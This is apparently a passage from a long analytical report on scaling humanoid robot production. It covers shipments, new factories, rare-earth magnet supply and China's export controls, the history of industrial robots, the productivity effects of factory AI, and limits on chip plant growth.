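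Growth may since have slowed. According to Counterpoint Research, shipments averaged 11,000 a quarter in the first half and rose to 16,000 in the third quarter, a pace that would double them in about eight months. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, and large orders or seasonal demand could distort it. But if shipments doubled every nine months, they would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027, close to the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière assume. Counterpoint expects shipments to more than triple in 2026, to over 50,000, so Todd's slow path of one doubling a year already looks too cautious for this early stage.

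Most of these robots don't do the kind of work that either estimate covers. More than 60 per cent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent, but "commercial" may include robots that companies rent out for performances.

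Many of the robots are also small, which makes it hard to test Todd's cost curve. AgiBot's first-half revenue, divided by the 9,700 humanoids that Counterpoint says it shipped, comes to at most $31,000 per robot. That is far below Todd's starting price of $100,000, but a small robot for stage shows costs less to make than one that can lift boxes, regardless of how much its maker has learned.

### New factories

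Factory space doesn't currently seem to limit production. In March the Chinese company Leju opened a plant in Guangdong that can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Aichi Prefecture (2026), a Japanese regional government. Leju shipped only 650 in the first half of the year. Even if all of them came from the new plant, it would have used about a fifth of its capacity from its opening through June.

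UBTECH, another Chinese maker with more demand to meet, opened a factory in Liuzhou on 12 September that should make more than 10,000 two-legged and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). The plant covers 14,000 square metres, so its target is about 0.07 robots per square foot a year, slightly below Denain and Rivière's 0.09. This supports their floor-space estimate and counts against Todd's, though the figure is also only a target.

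The Liuzhou line should finish a robot every ten minutes. Automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners into each robot, which then goes through over four hours of tests on its joints, walking and lifting. At full speed, at least 24 robots would have to be under test at any moment. That takes space and equipment, but it is very unlikely to keep humanoids in the laboratory for 20 years.

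At one robot every ten minutes, UBTECH's line would make 10,000 in less than 1,700 hours, or about seven hours a day over 250 working days. Running day and night, it could in theory make about 50,000 a year. But so far UBTECH has demonstrated this pace only in simulation and during the line's very recent start-up. Nobody has reported how many robots the plant makes in a normal week.

UBTECH's shipments rose before the plant could have contributed much. The company's share of Counterpoint's totals implies that it shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half and nearly 3,200 in the third quarter. It has also raised its 2026 target for its industrial model, the Walker S, to 5,000, up from between 2,000 and 3,000.

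Tesla plans to make far more robots. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has started early production of its Optimus robot at Fremont, where it also makes cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in October that the company had installed most of a line that can make a million robots a year. He said reaching this rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", and that customers could receive their first robots in 2027.

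If Tesla reached a million humanoids a year by the end of 2027, it would be making five times as many as Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world by then. But with six planetary reducers in each robot, it would need 6 million reducers a year, twice what the whole world makes, as well as up to 100 million actuators for the hands. Unless Tesla has arranged its own supply or designed joints that need fewer of these parts, the Fremont line could be ready long before there are enough parts to run it at full speed.

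## Where robot parts and magnets come from

Whether Tesla can get enough parts for a million humanoids a year depends mostly on the supply of actuators, the robots' motorised joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 28 actuators in the Optimus robot's body and 50 in its hands, where Denain and Rivière count twice as many. Even on McKinsey's lower count, a million robots would need 78 million actuators. Actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and most rely on magnets whose raw materials come mainly from China.

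### From ore to actuator

These raw materials are rare earths, a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry that occur mixed together in ore. To separate them, refiners dissolve the ore and stir the solution with an organic liquid that absorbs one metal slightly more readily than the next, then repeat the step in tank after tank. If each tank raised the ratio of one metal to another by 50%, a thousandfold increase would take about 17 tanks. Magnet makers then combine refined neodymium with iron and boron, grind the alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field to line up the grains, and heat it until it forms a solid block.

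An actuator maker builds the magnets into an electric motor, then adds an encoder and either a reducer or a roller screw.

| Step | Main producers | What slows new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | China, about 69% | Exploration, permits and construction, often a decade or more |
| Refining and magnet making | China, about 90% | Separation plants, special equipment and experienced staff |
| Motors | Many countries, with China especially strong | Little, since existing lines need only small changes |
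| Precision reducers | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | Special tools, and long tests by customers |
| Planetary roller screws | SKF (Sweden) and a few Asian firms | Few suppliers and long lead times |
| Encoders | Widely available | Finding models fast and robust enough for a walking robot |
| Actuator assembly | Mostly the robot makers themselves | A new factory: 6–9 months at best in China, two years or more in the West |

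China's lead in mechanical parts is less secure than its lead in magnets, but it is growing. Denain and Rivière write that Chinese reducer makers accept lower profits than their Japanese rivals and invest aggressively. The Chinese makers can also revise a design much faster, because their suppliers and customers are often in the same industrial cluster.

### Why robots use rare-earth magnets

The torque (turning force) of a motor and the heat in its windings are roughly

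torque = k × B × I and heat = I² × R,

where B is the strength of the magnetic field, I is the current, R is the resistance of the windings and k depends on the motor's size and shape. Ferrite, a cheap magnetic material based on iron oxide, gives about a third of the field of a neodymium magnet. A ferrite motor of the same size would therefore need three times the current for the same torque and would produce nine times the heat.

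A bigger motor would solve this, but extra weight in a limb is a particular problem because other joints have to lift it. If a wrist motor half a metre from the shoulder becomes 300 grams heavier, the shoulder needs about 1.5 newton-metres more torque to hold the arm out straight. That may require a bigger shoulder motor, which the legs must carry.

Engineers could also keep the weaker motor small and gear it down further, but the joint would then move more slowly. It would also be harder to push back, because the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, rises with the square of the gear ratio. This would make the robot more dangerous to bump into.

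Neodymium magnets also weaken when they get hot. Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, so the magnets work at higher temperatures. Heat was a problem for the robots that raced in Beijing, particularly in their hips, so many humanoids probably need these additives in their most heavily loaded joints.

Cars can do without rare earths more easily than robots can. In September 2026 Elon Musk said that the motor in Tesla's Cybercab, a self-driving taxi, contained none and gave the same range, which he called "extremely hard to achieve". David Zhang, who heads a vehicle engineers' association in Shanghai, called the motor largely a "commercial concept" and doubted that its performance was proven, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla has a rare-earth-free motor. Should China be worried?* (2026). Even if Musk is right, a slightly heavier motor makes little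 difference to a car but is a problem in a robot's wrist.

### Which exports need a licence

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) introduced the controls in two rounds and has suspended only the second.

| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Six notices on more rare earths, processing equipment and technology, foreign-made goods, battery materials and industrial diamonds | Suspended |
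| 7 November 2025 | Suspension of all six until 10 November 2026 | Extended |
| 9 November 2026 | Suspension continued until 10 January 2027 | In force |

The seven elements in MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) are samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule took effect on the day the ministry issued it and applies to exports to every country. For robot makers, the important items are samarium-cobalt magnets and neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium.

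Plain neodymium magnets are not on the list, and finished motors don't appear to be either. A robot maker could avoid the licence by using plain magnets in joints that stay cool, or by buying finished motors from China. But buying the motors would make the company even more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

Less than three weeks after the rule took effect, Musk said it was affecting production of Optimus. China wanted assurance that the magnets would not have a military use, and Tesla was negotiating for a licence, according to Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025), which draws on Reuters. Licences took from several weeks to several months. Ferra.ru gives no figure for lost production, and magnets may no longer be Tesla's main problem. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that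 in October 2026 Musk put off customer deliveries until late 2027 because of the robot's hands, durability and AI.

The October 2025 notices went much further. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required foreign companies to get China's permission to export certain goods made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. These goods included parts and modules containing the controlled magnets. For example, a $500 actuator made in Japan would have needed a Chinese licence to be exported to Germany if its magnets contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

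Another of the notices, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025), covered equipment for processing rare earths, including the tanks that refiners use to separate them. It could have slowed the construction of refineries abroad, the most obvious way to avoid the other controls.

China suspended the notices after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, so it never took effect. Even so, Project Blue, a research firm that covers critical minerals, found that many rare-earth products were held up at ports. Exporters were unsure which licences they needed, and some with valid permits still delayed shipments.

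China's April licensing requirement for rare-earth magnets stayed in place after the deal, as JD Supra's legal note *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* confirms. The official suspension, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025), lists only the six October notices. The White House described the deal as a pause on "sweeping controls on rare-earth magnets", in the words of Fortune (2025), which is easy to misread as the end of magnet licensing.

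The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, MOFCOM extended it by two months without further explanation, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) notes that the extension began on 11 November, leaving no gap. China still required licences for the seven elements on 1 December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

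A separate pause in China's export controls, which runs until 27 January 2027, covers gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials bound for the US. Superhard materials matter for robots because toolmakers use them to grind hardened steel parts such as gears. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China still bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to US military users. The ban could cause problems for any robot maker that also supplies the US military.

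### The cost of avoiding Chinese parts

McKinsey estimates that the parts for a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000, but it doesn't compare robots built with and without Chinese parts. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells advice to manufacturers, and its article urges suppliers to invest in the parts it expects to run short.

The effect of a price difference is easier to estimate than the difference itself. Suppose the $100,000 robot from the earlier hourly-cost example contains $50,000 of parts, including $25,000 of actuators, and the maker passes on only the extra cost of buying actuators outside China. The last column shows the cost of having the robot do as much work as a person does in an hour.

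| Price of non-Chinese actuators | Price of robot | Cost of an hour's worth of work |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinese | $100,000 | $27.00 |
| 1.5 times | $112,500 | $28.88 |
| Twice | $125,000 | $30.75 |
| Three times | $150,000 | $34.50 |

A worker in the example costs $30 an hour, so doubling the price of actuators would make the robot more expensive than the worker. But if better AI let the robot work as fast as a person, instead of half as fast, it would cost only $15.38 an hour even with the more expensive actuators. Countries that avoid Chinese parts would therefore be at a serious disadvantage while robots are barely profitable, but at a much smaller one once robots work well.

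Magnets probably add little to the cost of a robot. If a humanoid contained 3 kilograms of them at $100 a kilogram, tripling the price would add $600. The danger for a manufacturer is being unable to get suitable magnets, because it can't finish a $100,000 robot without them.

### What electric cars help with, and what they don't

The electric-car industry already makes many of the parts that humanoids need. McKinsey sees little risk of a shortage of motors, power electronics, standard bearings, cameras or battery cells, because carmakers and electronics firms buy them in huge numbers. Robot makers still have to adapt and certify these parts. China benefits most from this overlap because its electric-car industry is so large.

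Demand from carmakers has helped build a large magnet industry, but carmakers also compete with robot makers for magnets, and both depend on China for them. McKinsey therefore puts magnets in its highest-risk group, along with strain wave reducers and roller screws.

Force and touch sensors get little help from cars. A robot fitting a plug into a socket needs to know how hard it is pushing and whether the plug has begun to twist. A six-axis sensor in the wrist measures force in three directions and torque around three axes. It does this by converting six electrical signals, V, into six forces and torques, F:

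F = C × V,

where C is a table of 36 numbers. Small differences in manufacturing make this table different for each sensor, so technicians apply known loads and work out the numbers one sensor at a time. McKinsey finds little automation in this work. More machine tools alone would therefore not produce many more sensors, since suppliers also need equipment and people to calibrate them.

Touch sensors are at an earlier stage of development. Many of the best come from start-ups and research groups, and there is no standard design that a large factory could copy. A supplier that builds a production line for the wrong design could end up with no buyers.

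Suppliers of all these parts won't build special production lines for a few thousand robots, but robots will stay expensive until somebody does. McKinsey says some firms are entering the market anyway. One large car-parts supplier signed three agreements in five months to provide humanoid actuators, and the German company Bosch will supply parts to the robot maker Neura. Bosch's investment arm is also investing in China's robot industry through a joint venture with Galbot.

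### Bans, tariffs and new magnet plants

By the end of July 2026 the US had banned imports of Chinese robots. China threatened to retaliate, and could use rare earths and Tesla's and Nvidia's access to its market as leverage, according to *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*. The ban protects US robot makers from cheaper rivals, but gives them no new source of magnets or gears. It also cuts US buyers off from most of the world's supply of humanoids, because Chinese companies account for more than 97 per cent of shipments, according to TechNode.

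Tariffs are harder to predict. In November China kept its extra 10 per cent tariff on US goods and suspended another 24 per cent for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026). China's tariff commission noted that the US planned to replace its emergency tariffs, which had been ruled invalid, with tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. If the new tariffs cover robot parts, they will raise costs for the US factories that the import ban is meant to help. A 25 per cent tariff on $25,000 of Chinese actuators would add $6,250 to the cost of each robot.

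The US, the EU and Japan have responded to the magnet problem with a partnership on critical minerals, according to The Standard's *US EU and Japan announce partnership on critical mineral supply chains*. In January 2026, Japan also sent a ship to look for rare earths.

A new plant making 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year could supply about 330,000 humanoid robots, at 3 kilograms of magnets per robot. That is more than 20 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. But carmakers, wind-turbine makers and armed forces would want the same magnets. The plant would also need refined neodymium and, for hot-running motors, dysprosium or terbium. If these still came from China, the plant would only replace dependence on Chinese magnets with dependence on Chinese rare earths.

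A new magnet plant outside China would also need customers willing to pay more than the Chinese price. Whenever China relaxes its export controls, buyers have a reason to return to cheaper Chinese magnets, which could bankrupt the plant. Governments can prevent this by guaranteeing a minimum price or buying part of the output, but they have to keep doing so even in years without a shortage.

### Shortages that money can end

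Most shortages of reducers, screws and sensors should end within a few years of a surge in demand. Higher prices would encourage suppliers to buy tools and train staff, as reducer makers already plan to do. These shortages would affect every country, though countries with their own suppliers may get parts first.

A government can stop magnet exports in a day, as the April 2025 rule showed, and buyers can't replace the lost supply nearly as quickly, however much they spend. Suppose robot output doubles every nine months, and a dispute over licences stops its growth for six months. Output would then stay 37 per cent below the path it was on before, even if it went back to doubling at the same rate. A single dispute would therefore delay growth without slowing it permanently. But if growth stopped for six months in every two years, the average doubling time would rise from nine months to twelve.

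Stockpiles protect cheaply against short stoppages. On the same assumptions, enough magnets for 100,000 humanoids would weigh 300 tonnes and cost $30 million, while the robots would sell for $10 billion. But companies need Chinese licences to stockpile the most important magnets, so they have to start before a dispute begins.

China is best placed to expand robot production quickly because it controls most of the magnet supply and has a growing share of the mechanical parts. But it isn't self-sufficient. McKinsey says most humanoid makers use ready-made computing modules, especially Nvidia's Jetson series, and the US government could restrict their export. Chinese companies might replace those modules more easily than US companies could replace magnets, but they would have to adapt their software and retest their robots.

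The US has strong AI and computing companies, but it is exposed to shortages of magnets and precision parts. If robots became good enough to cause a surge in demand, US robot production could fall behind China's even with better software. Japan makes excellent reducers and Europe has strong makers of screws and linear guides, so both could earn a lot from a robot boom elsewhere. To build large numbers of robots themselves, they would still need magnets from China or from new refineries and magnet plants that will take years to build.

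## What factory automation programmes have delivered

Most humanoids are too new to have a production record, but factories have used simpler robots for more than sixty years. That history is the best evidence of how quickly factories produce more goods once a machine can do a task. Future robots may raise production faster than the older ones did, because the older ones could do only a narrow range of jobs.

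### Five million robots

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The IFR represents robot makers, among others. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, puts the number of new robots installed that year at 603,000, up from 254,000 in 2015. Installations therefore doubled in about eight years, the same rate Denain and Rivière found for robotic arms.

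Some of the new robots only replaced old ones. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports a stock of 4.664 million robots in 2024, so growth of 9 per cent added about 420,000. The other 180,000 or so new robots, three in ten, replaced robots that factories had retired.

The densities in the last column come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

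| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 152 |

China installed 59 per cent of the new robots and accounted for nearly all of the growth. It had installed 295,000 in 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined* (2025). Installations in the rest of the world rose from about 247,000 to 249,000.

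China's robot density is much lower than many people believe. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* put it at 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2023, third in the world. A later release, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, used updated Chinese labour statistics and gave 166 for 2024, 22nd in the world. The figure fell because the updated statistics count far more factory workers. With a stock of about 2 million robots, a density of 166 implies about 120 million workers, while 470 would have implied fewer than 43 million. The blogger ameliakmichael calculated a density of 167 in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated* before IFR changed its figure.

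The revision also changes the comparison with the US, which has nearly 13 million factory workers. Both countries installed about 30 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2025, so China installs more robots mostly because it has more workers. However, China's robot density has risen 147 per cent since 2020, compared with 24 per cent in North America.

The IFR expects AI to make robots more capable and cheaper to program. Yet it forecasts only 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 per cent a year after 2026. Forecasts like this tend to extend past trends and would probably miss a sudden jump in demand, but this one suggests the industry isn't preparing for such a jump.

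### China's robot programmes

The Chinese government launched Made in China 2025 in 2015 to modernise factories and replace foreign suppliers. The plan named robots and advanced machine tools among ten priority industries. The government supported these industries with research grants, state investment funds, cheap loans and tax breaks, and local governments added their own subsidies. Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, refunded part of the cost of machines that replaced workers.

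A roadmap by Chinese government advisers aimed for domestic brands to hold 70 per cent of China's industrial robot market by 2025. The 2023 "Robot+" plan aimed to double the country's robot density between 2020 and 2025. The current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*. A separate plan for AI in manufacturing, from January 2026, calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 model applications by 2027. Those two targets measure AI use in factories, so China could meet them without increasing output.

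Robot density rose by well over the planned 100 per cent, but Chinese brands fell short of the target of 70 per cent of their home market. They held 55 per cent in 2025, down from 57 per cent in 2024 but far above their share of around 28 per cent over the previous decade.

The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, told reporters that China's success in modernising its industry "is based on its national robotics strategy", according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). She is also an executive at a robot maker and offered no estimate of what would have happened without the strategy. Rising wages, an ageing workforce and booming electronics and electric-car industries would have led Chinese firms to buy many robots anyway.

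The figures for 2025 suggest that robot installations depended heavily on demand in particular industries. Carmakers installed 38 per cent more robots than in 2024, while installations fell by 37 per cent in food and drink and by 92 per cent in textiles, although the same national strategy covered all three industries. Foreign robot brands' sales in China grew by 27 per cent and Chinese brands' by 15 per cent, which a policy of replacing foreign suppliers does not easily explain.

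Subsidies can look effective even when they change little. Suppose a city refunds $10,000 on each $50,000 robot, and firms claim the refund on 100 robots. If they would have bought 80 of them anyway, the city has paid $1 million for 20 extra robots, or $50,000 each, which is the full price of a robot.

To measure a programme's effect, researchers have to compare firms or places that received support with similar ones that did not. The economists Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li did this for listed Chinese companies in the early years of Made in China 2025. They found that companies received more subsidies because of the programme, but they found little evidence that it raised productivity, patents or profits. Their study covers all the priority industries, so the effect on robot use could have been larger.

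Evidence from robot prices gives more reason to think that subsidies can work. A 2024 study by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, found that when robots became cheaper, industries bought more of them. The industries also employed more people, because they became more productive and expanded. A subsidy lowers the price in much the same way, so China's programmes probably sped up automation, but nobody has shown by how much.

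### How much robots add to productivity

The best-known estimate of how robots affect output comes from *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. An industry that is already growing fast has more money to spend on robots, so a link between robots and growth doesn't show that the robots caused the growth. Graetz and Michaels therefore also looked at how well each industry's tasks suited robots. An industry with a lot of lifting or welding had a reason to buy robots regardless of how well business was going.

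"Robots at Work", a 2018 paper by Graetz and Michaels, found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour between 1993 and 2007, and also lowered prices. Over those 14 years, this made output per hour about 5 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a large contribution from a single kind of machine, but robots would have to contribute about 28 times as much to add the 10 percentage points a year that some advocates of fast growth expect.

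The total is modest partly because robots spread to few industries. Between 2004 and 2016, carmakers took 81 per cent of the new industrial robots in the US, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). Installing a robot has a large fixed cost for engineering, safety equipment and programming, which carmakers can spread over very many identical parts.

The Industrial Brain, in *Two AIs*, a newsletter on manufacturing, puts the cost of automating a full production line at more than $500,000. That is more than 50 cents a part if the line makes a million parts over its life, and more than $100 a part if it makes 5,000.

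Chris Albert, who runs a Florida firm that makes boat anchors with four machinists and three warehouse workers, told a City University of New York journalism site that he didn't see robots walking around his shop floor. Other manufacturers the site interviewed preferred robots built for specific tasks to humanoids.

AI could change this by reducing the fixed cost. Path Robotics sells welding machines that sense each part and adjust to it, so an engineer doesn't have to program every weld. A representative of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, a Path partner, said this would help with "10,000 things done just once". If setting up a new job cost $5,000 instead of $500,000, automating a run of 5,000 parts would cost $1 a part. Graetz and Michaels' estimate would then be a poor guide to the future, because robots could enter most of the industries where the fixed cost has kept them out. But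 so far, the evidence for such savings comes mainly from the companies that sell the machines.

### Why AI first lowered productivity in US factories

Factories can also use AI without new robots, for example to inspect products, schedule work or predict when a machine will break. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US plants to show that 22.8 per cent used any AI in 2021. Most of the plants that used AI did so for only a small part of their work.

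*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, an earlier working paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), examines what happened to plants that used AI. It combines the 2021 survey with data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms and measures AI use with an index. The estimates below are for a plant or firm one standard deviation higher on that index, which is a typical distance from the average.

| Comparison | Result with more AI |
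|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | Productivity 1.3% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise | Productivity 44% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Performance about 2% lower |
| Firms' growth from 2017 to 2021 | Faster growth in sales, jobs and output per worker |

Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. The first and third estimates are small but fairly believable. Well-run firms are more likely to adopt new technology, which should make AI look better than it is, yet the estimates are still negative.

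The 44 per cent figure needs more caution. McElheran and colleagues based it on managers' answers to a question about what held back AI at their plants. Plants that didn't report a lack of AI expertise scored roughly 0.08 standard deviations higher on the index, and the result implies that they were also about 5 per cent less productive. The estimate comes from attributing that whole gap to the small difference in AI use and scaling it up to a full standard deviation. But some managers may not have mentioned expertise because they had never seriously considered AI, and their plants could have been less productive for other reasons.

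McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make small custom batches and in firms with a single plant, two groups in which expertise made no difference to AI use. In those groups, the managers' answers had no clear relation to productivity either. That is reassuring, but these plants are unusual and the test can't rule the problem out. Even if the estimate is right, it applies to only about 3 per cent of plants, which had little digital data to train AI on and usually had head offices elsewhere.

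#### What happens during the dip

Introducing AI disrupts a production process that already works. An AI system that controls a machine may have to try many settings to find better ones, and bad settings waste material. If it speeds up one station, half-finished goods pile up in front of the next. Managers who don't yet trust the system may keep the old process running alongside it. This account fits the survey data, in which plants with more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff.

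Plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity. Many had relied on workers to notice problems, write them on a whiteboard and review the results with managers. After adopting AI, these plants became less likely to review performance with shop-floor staff or tell them the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in productivity at older plants, though the estimate uses the same method as the 44 per cent figure.

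The abandoned practices may also have held knowledge that the AI lacked. The Industrial Brain gives the example of a machinist who knows that one machine drifts by two thousandths of an inch when the room gets hotter than 85°F. If the plant dismisses the machinist before anyone writes this down, it will make worse parts until someone rediscovers it. The Industrial Brain also cites industry estimates that up to 70 per cent of critical manufacturing knowledge is unrecorded, though that figure is hard to verify.

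Factories can take years to make up the output they lose when they adopt AI. At younger plants, greater use of AI was associated with growth in output per worker that was about 2 percentage points higher over four years, or half a point a year. Suppose a factory loses 2 per cent of its output when it adopts AI and then grows half a point a year faster. Its output returns to its old path after four years, but its total gains match its earlier losses only after eight. This example is optimistic in one respect, because the growth figures leave out firms that closed.

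If many factories adopted AI at once, national productivity could therefore fall at first. At least for older plants, this counts against the idea that AI will quickly raise output by directing people and existing machines.

There are two reasons to expect a shallower dip in future. The AI in the survey predates chatbots, and current models could help plan the changes, translate data from old machines and interview workers about what they know. Firms can also apply lessons from one plant in another. Plants without AI were about 40 per cent more productive per worker when their firm used more of it elsewhere, although this estimate too comes from a method that tends to give very large numbers.

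### A robot factory and a car factory

The closest thing to a factory without workers is a plant near Mount Fuji that the Japanese company FANUC has operated since 2001. Robots there make parts for other robots and help to assemble them. According to press accounts, the plant makes about 50 robots a day and can run for up to 30 days without supervision, though other accounts mention four workers per shift.

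The tasks at FANUC's plant suit machines because the parts are rigid, the designs change slowly, and the company designs both the robots that do the work and the robots they build. People still repair the equipment, develop new models and install the finished robots at customers' factories. Other companies supply metal, chips and many of the components.

Robots have been building robots since 2001 without starting an industrial explosion. This is consistent with Forethought's argument, which requires robots to do nearly all the work from the mine onwards. Automating only one factory in the chain can have little effect on the total labour needed. In the earlier example of a robot that takes 1,000 hours of human work to make, removing every worker from a final plant that accounts for 50 of those hours would save only 5 per cent.

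Tesla tried to automate much more varied work. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week on a highly automated line by the end of 2017, but made only about 2,400 in the whole of the last quarter. In April 2018 Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated". McElheran and colleagues cite the case as an example of automation that held up production.

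Robots were already good at welding car bodies, at Tesla and elsewhere. Tesla struggled to automate parts delivery and final assembly, where workers fit seats, wires and trim inside the car. It built a complicated network of conveyors to deliver parts, then removed it when it didn't work. A machine meant to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack had difficulty picking up the fluffy material. Tesla then tested whether the mats reduced noise, found that they made no noticeable difference, and stopped using them.

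The company reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June 2018, about six months late. It did so with help from an extra assembly line, set up in a large tent, which relied much more on people.

Soft and flexible parts were hard for robots to handle, as they were at the Beijing games eight years later, but poor planning did as much damage. Tesla automated a step it could have deleted, and it installed many untested systems together, so a fault in one could stop the rest. If ten linked stations each work 95 per cent of the time and any stoppage halts the line, the line runs only about 60 per cent of the time. Better AI might have shown in a simulation that the mats were useless, and also handled them better, since today's robots can see and adjust in ways that 2018 robots could not.

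### Chip plants as a hard case

Semiconductor plants are more automated than car plants. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, between hundreds or thousands of machines. People mostly maintain and repair the machines. A wafer goes through thousands of steps and may take months to finish. If automation alone removed physical limits, chip production should be able to grow very quickly.

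One engineer who builds AI tools for a US chip plant expects the opposite. He estimates that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the yearly growth of chip production from 7 per cent to between 8.4 and 9.1 per cent over the next two to three years. Growth in the most advanced chips would rise from 14 per cent to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent. Adding capable humanoid robots would hardly change the result. After three years, the world would make only 4 to 6 per cent more chips than otherwise.

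His reasons are mostly about equipment. A leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and he estimates its output at about 65 a year. Each machine takes four or five months to assemble, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Once a leading-edge plant opens, engineers have historically needed another one to two years of trial production to get enough working chips from each wafer.

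He got the growth figures by multiplying the current rates by 1.2 and 1.3 rather than by using a model. He describes that range as ultimately a guess, so the assumptions behind it matter more than the exact figures.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about time. If a plant takes at least two years to build, almost every plant that opens in the next three years is already planned or under construction. Better thinking can speed up the last stages, but investment prompted by the new AI will produce few chips before the period ends. Almost any estimate for a period of two to three years would therefore be low, even if AI eventually had an enormous effect.

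The engineer seems too pessimistic about yield, the share of chips that work. If AI raised the yield from 70 to 90 per cent, the same machines would produce 29 per cent more working chips. Spread over three years, that alone would lift growth from 7 to 16 per cent a year. Mature plants have much less room to improve, so the gain for the whole industry would be far smaller. But for the newest chips, which matter most to AI, the gain could easily exceed the engineer's range. His objection that nobody can simulate all the interactions between thousands of steps is convincing, but AI could still learn more from each real production run, for instance by trying different settings on different wafers in the same batch.

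Some of the fixed times he lists also matter less than they seem to. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, which is at most 4 per cent of the time needed to build a plant, and builders can often keep building before then. The long wait for lithography machines is a much more serious limit.

His case against humanoids is stronger. Chip plants already have purpose-built machines that are cleaner and more reliable than a humanoid would be, and a repair robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin very expensive equipment. New technicians can learn entry-level jobs in 8 to 10 weeks, so a shortage of them should be easier to fix than a shortage of lithography machines. But robots could also work on building sites and at the companies that supply ASML, where they would compete with less automation.

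Over ten years, companies can build new plants and the factories that make their tools. The next table compares the 7 per cent baseline, the top of the engineer's range, and a case in which growth jumps to 25 per cent after the third year.

| Yearly growth in chip production | Output after 3 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% throughout | 1.23 times today's | 1.97 times |
| 9.1% throughout | 1.30 times | 2.39 times |
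| 9.1% for three years, then 25% | 1.30 times | 6.19 times |

The second and third cases are identical throughout the period the engineer considers, but by year ten the third produces more than twice as much as the second. To achieve the third case, suppliers would have to deliver about three times as many new tools in year four as in year three, and 25 per cent more every year after that.

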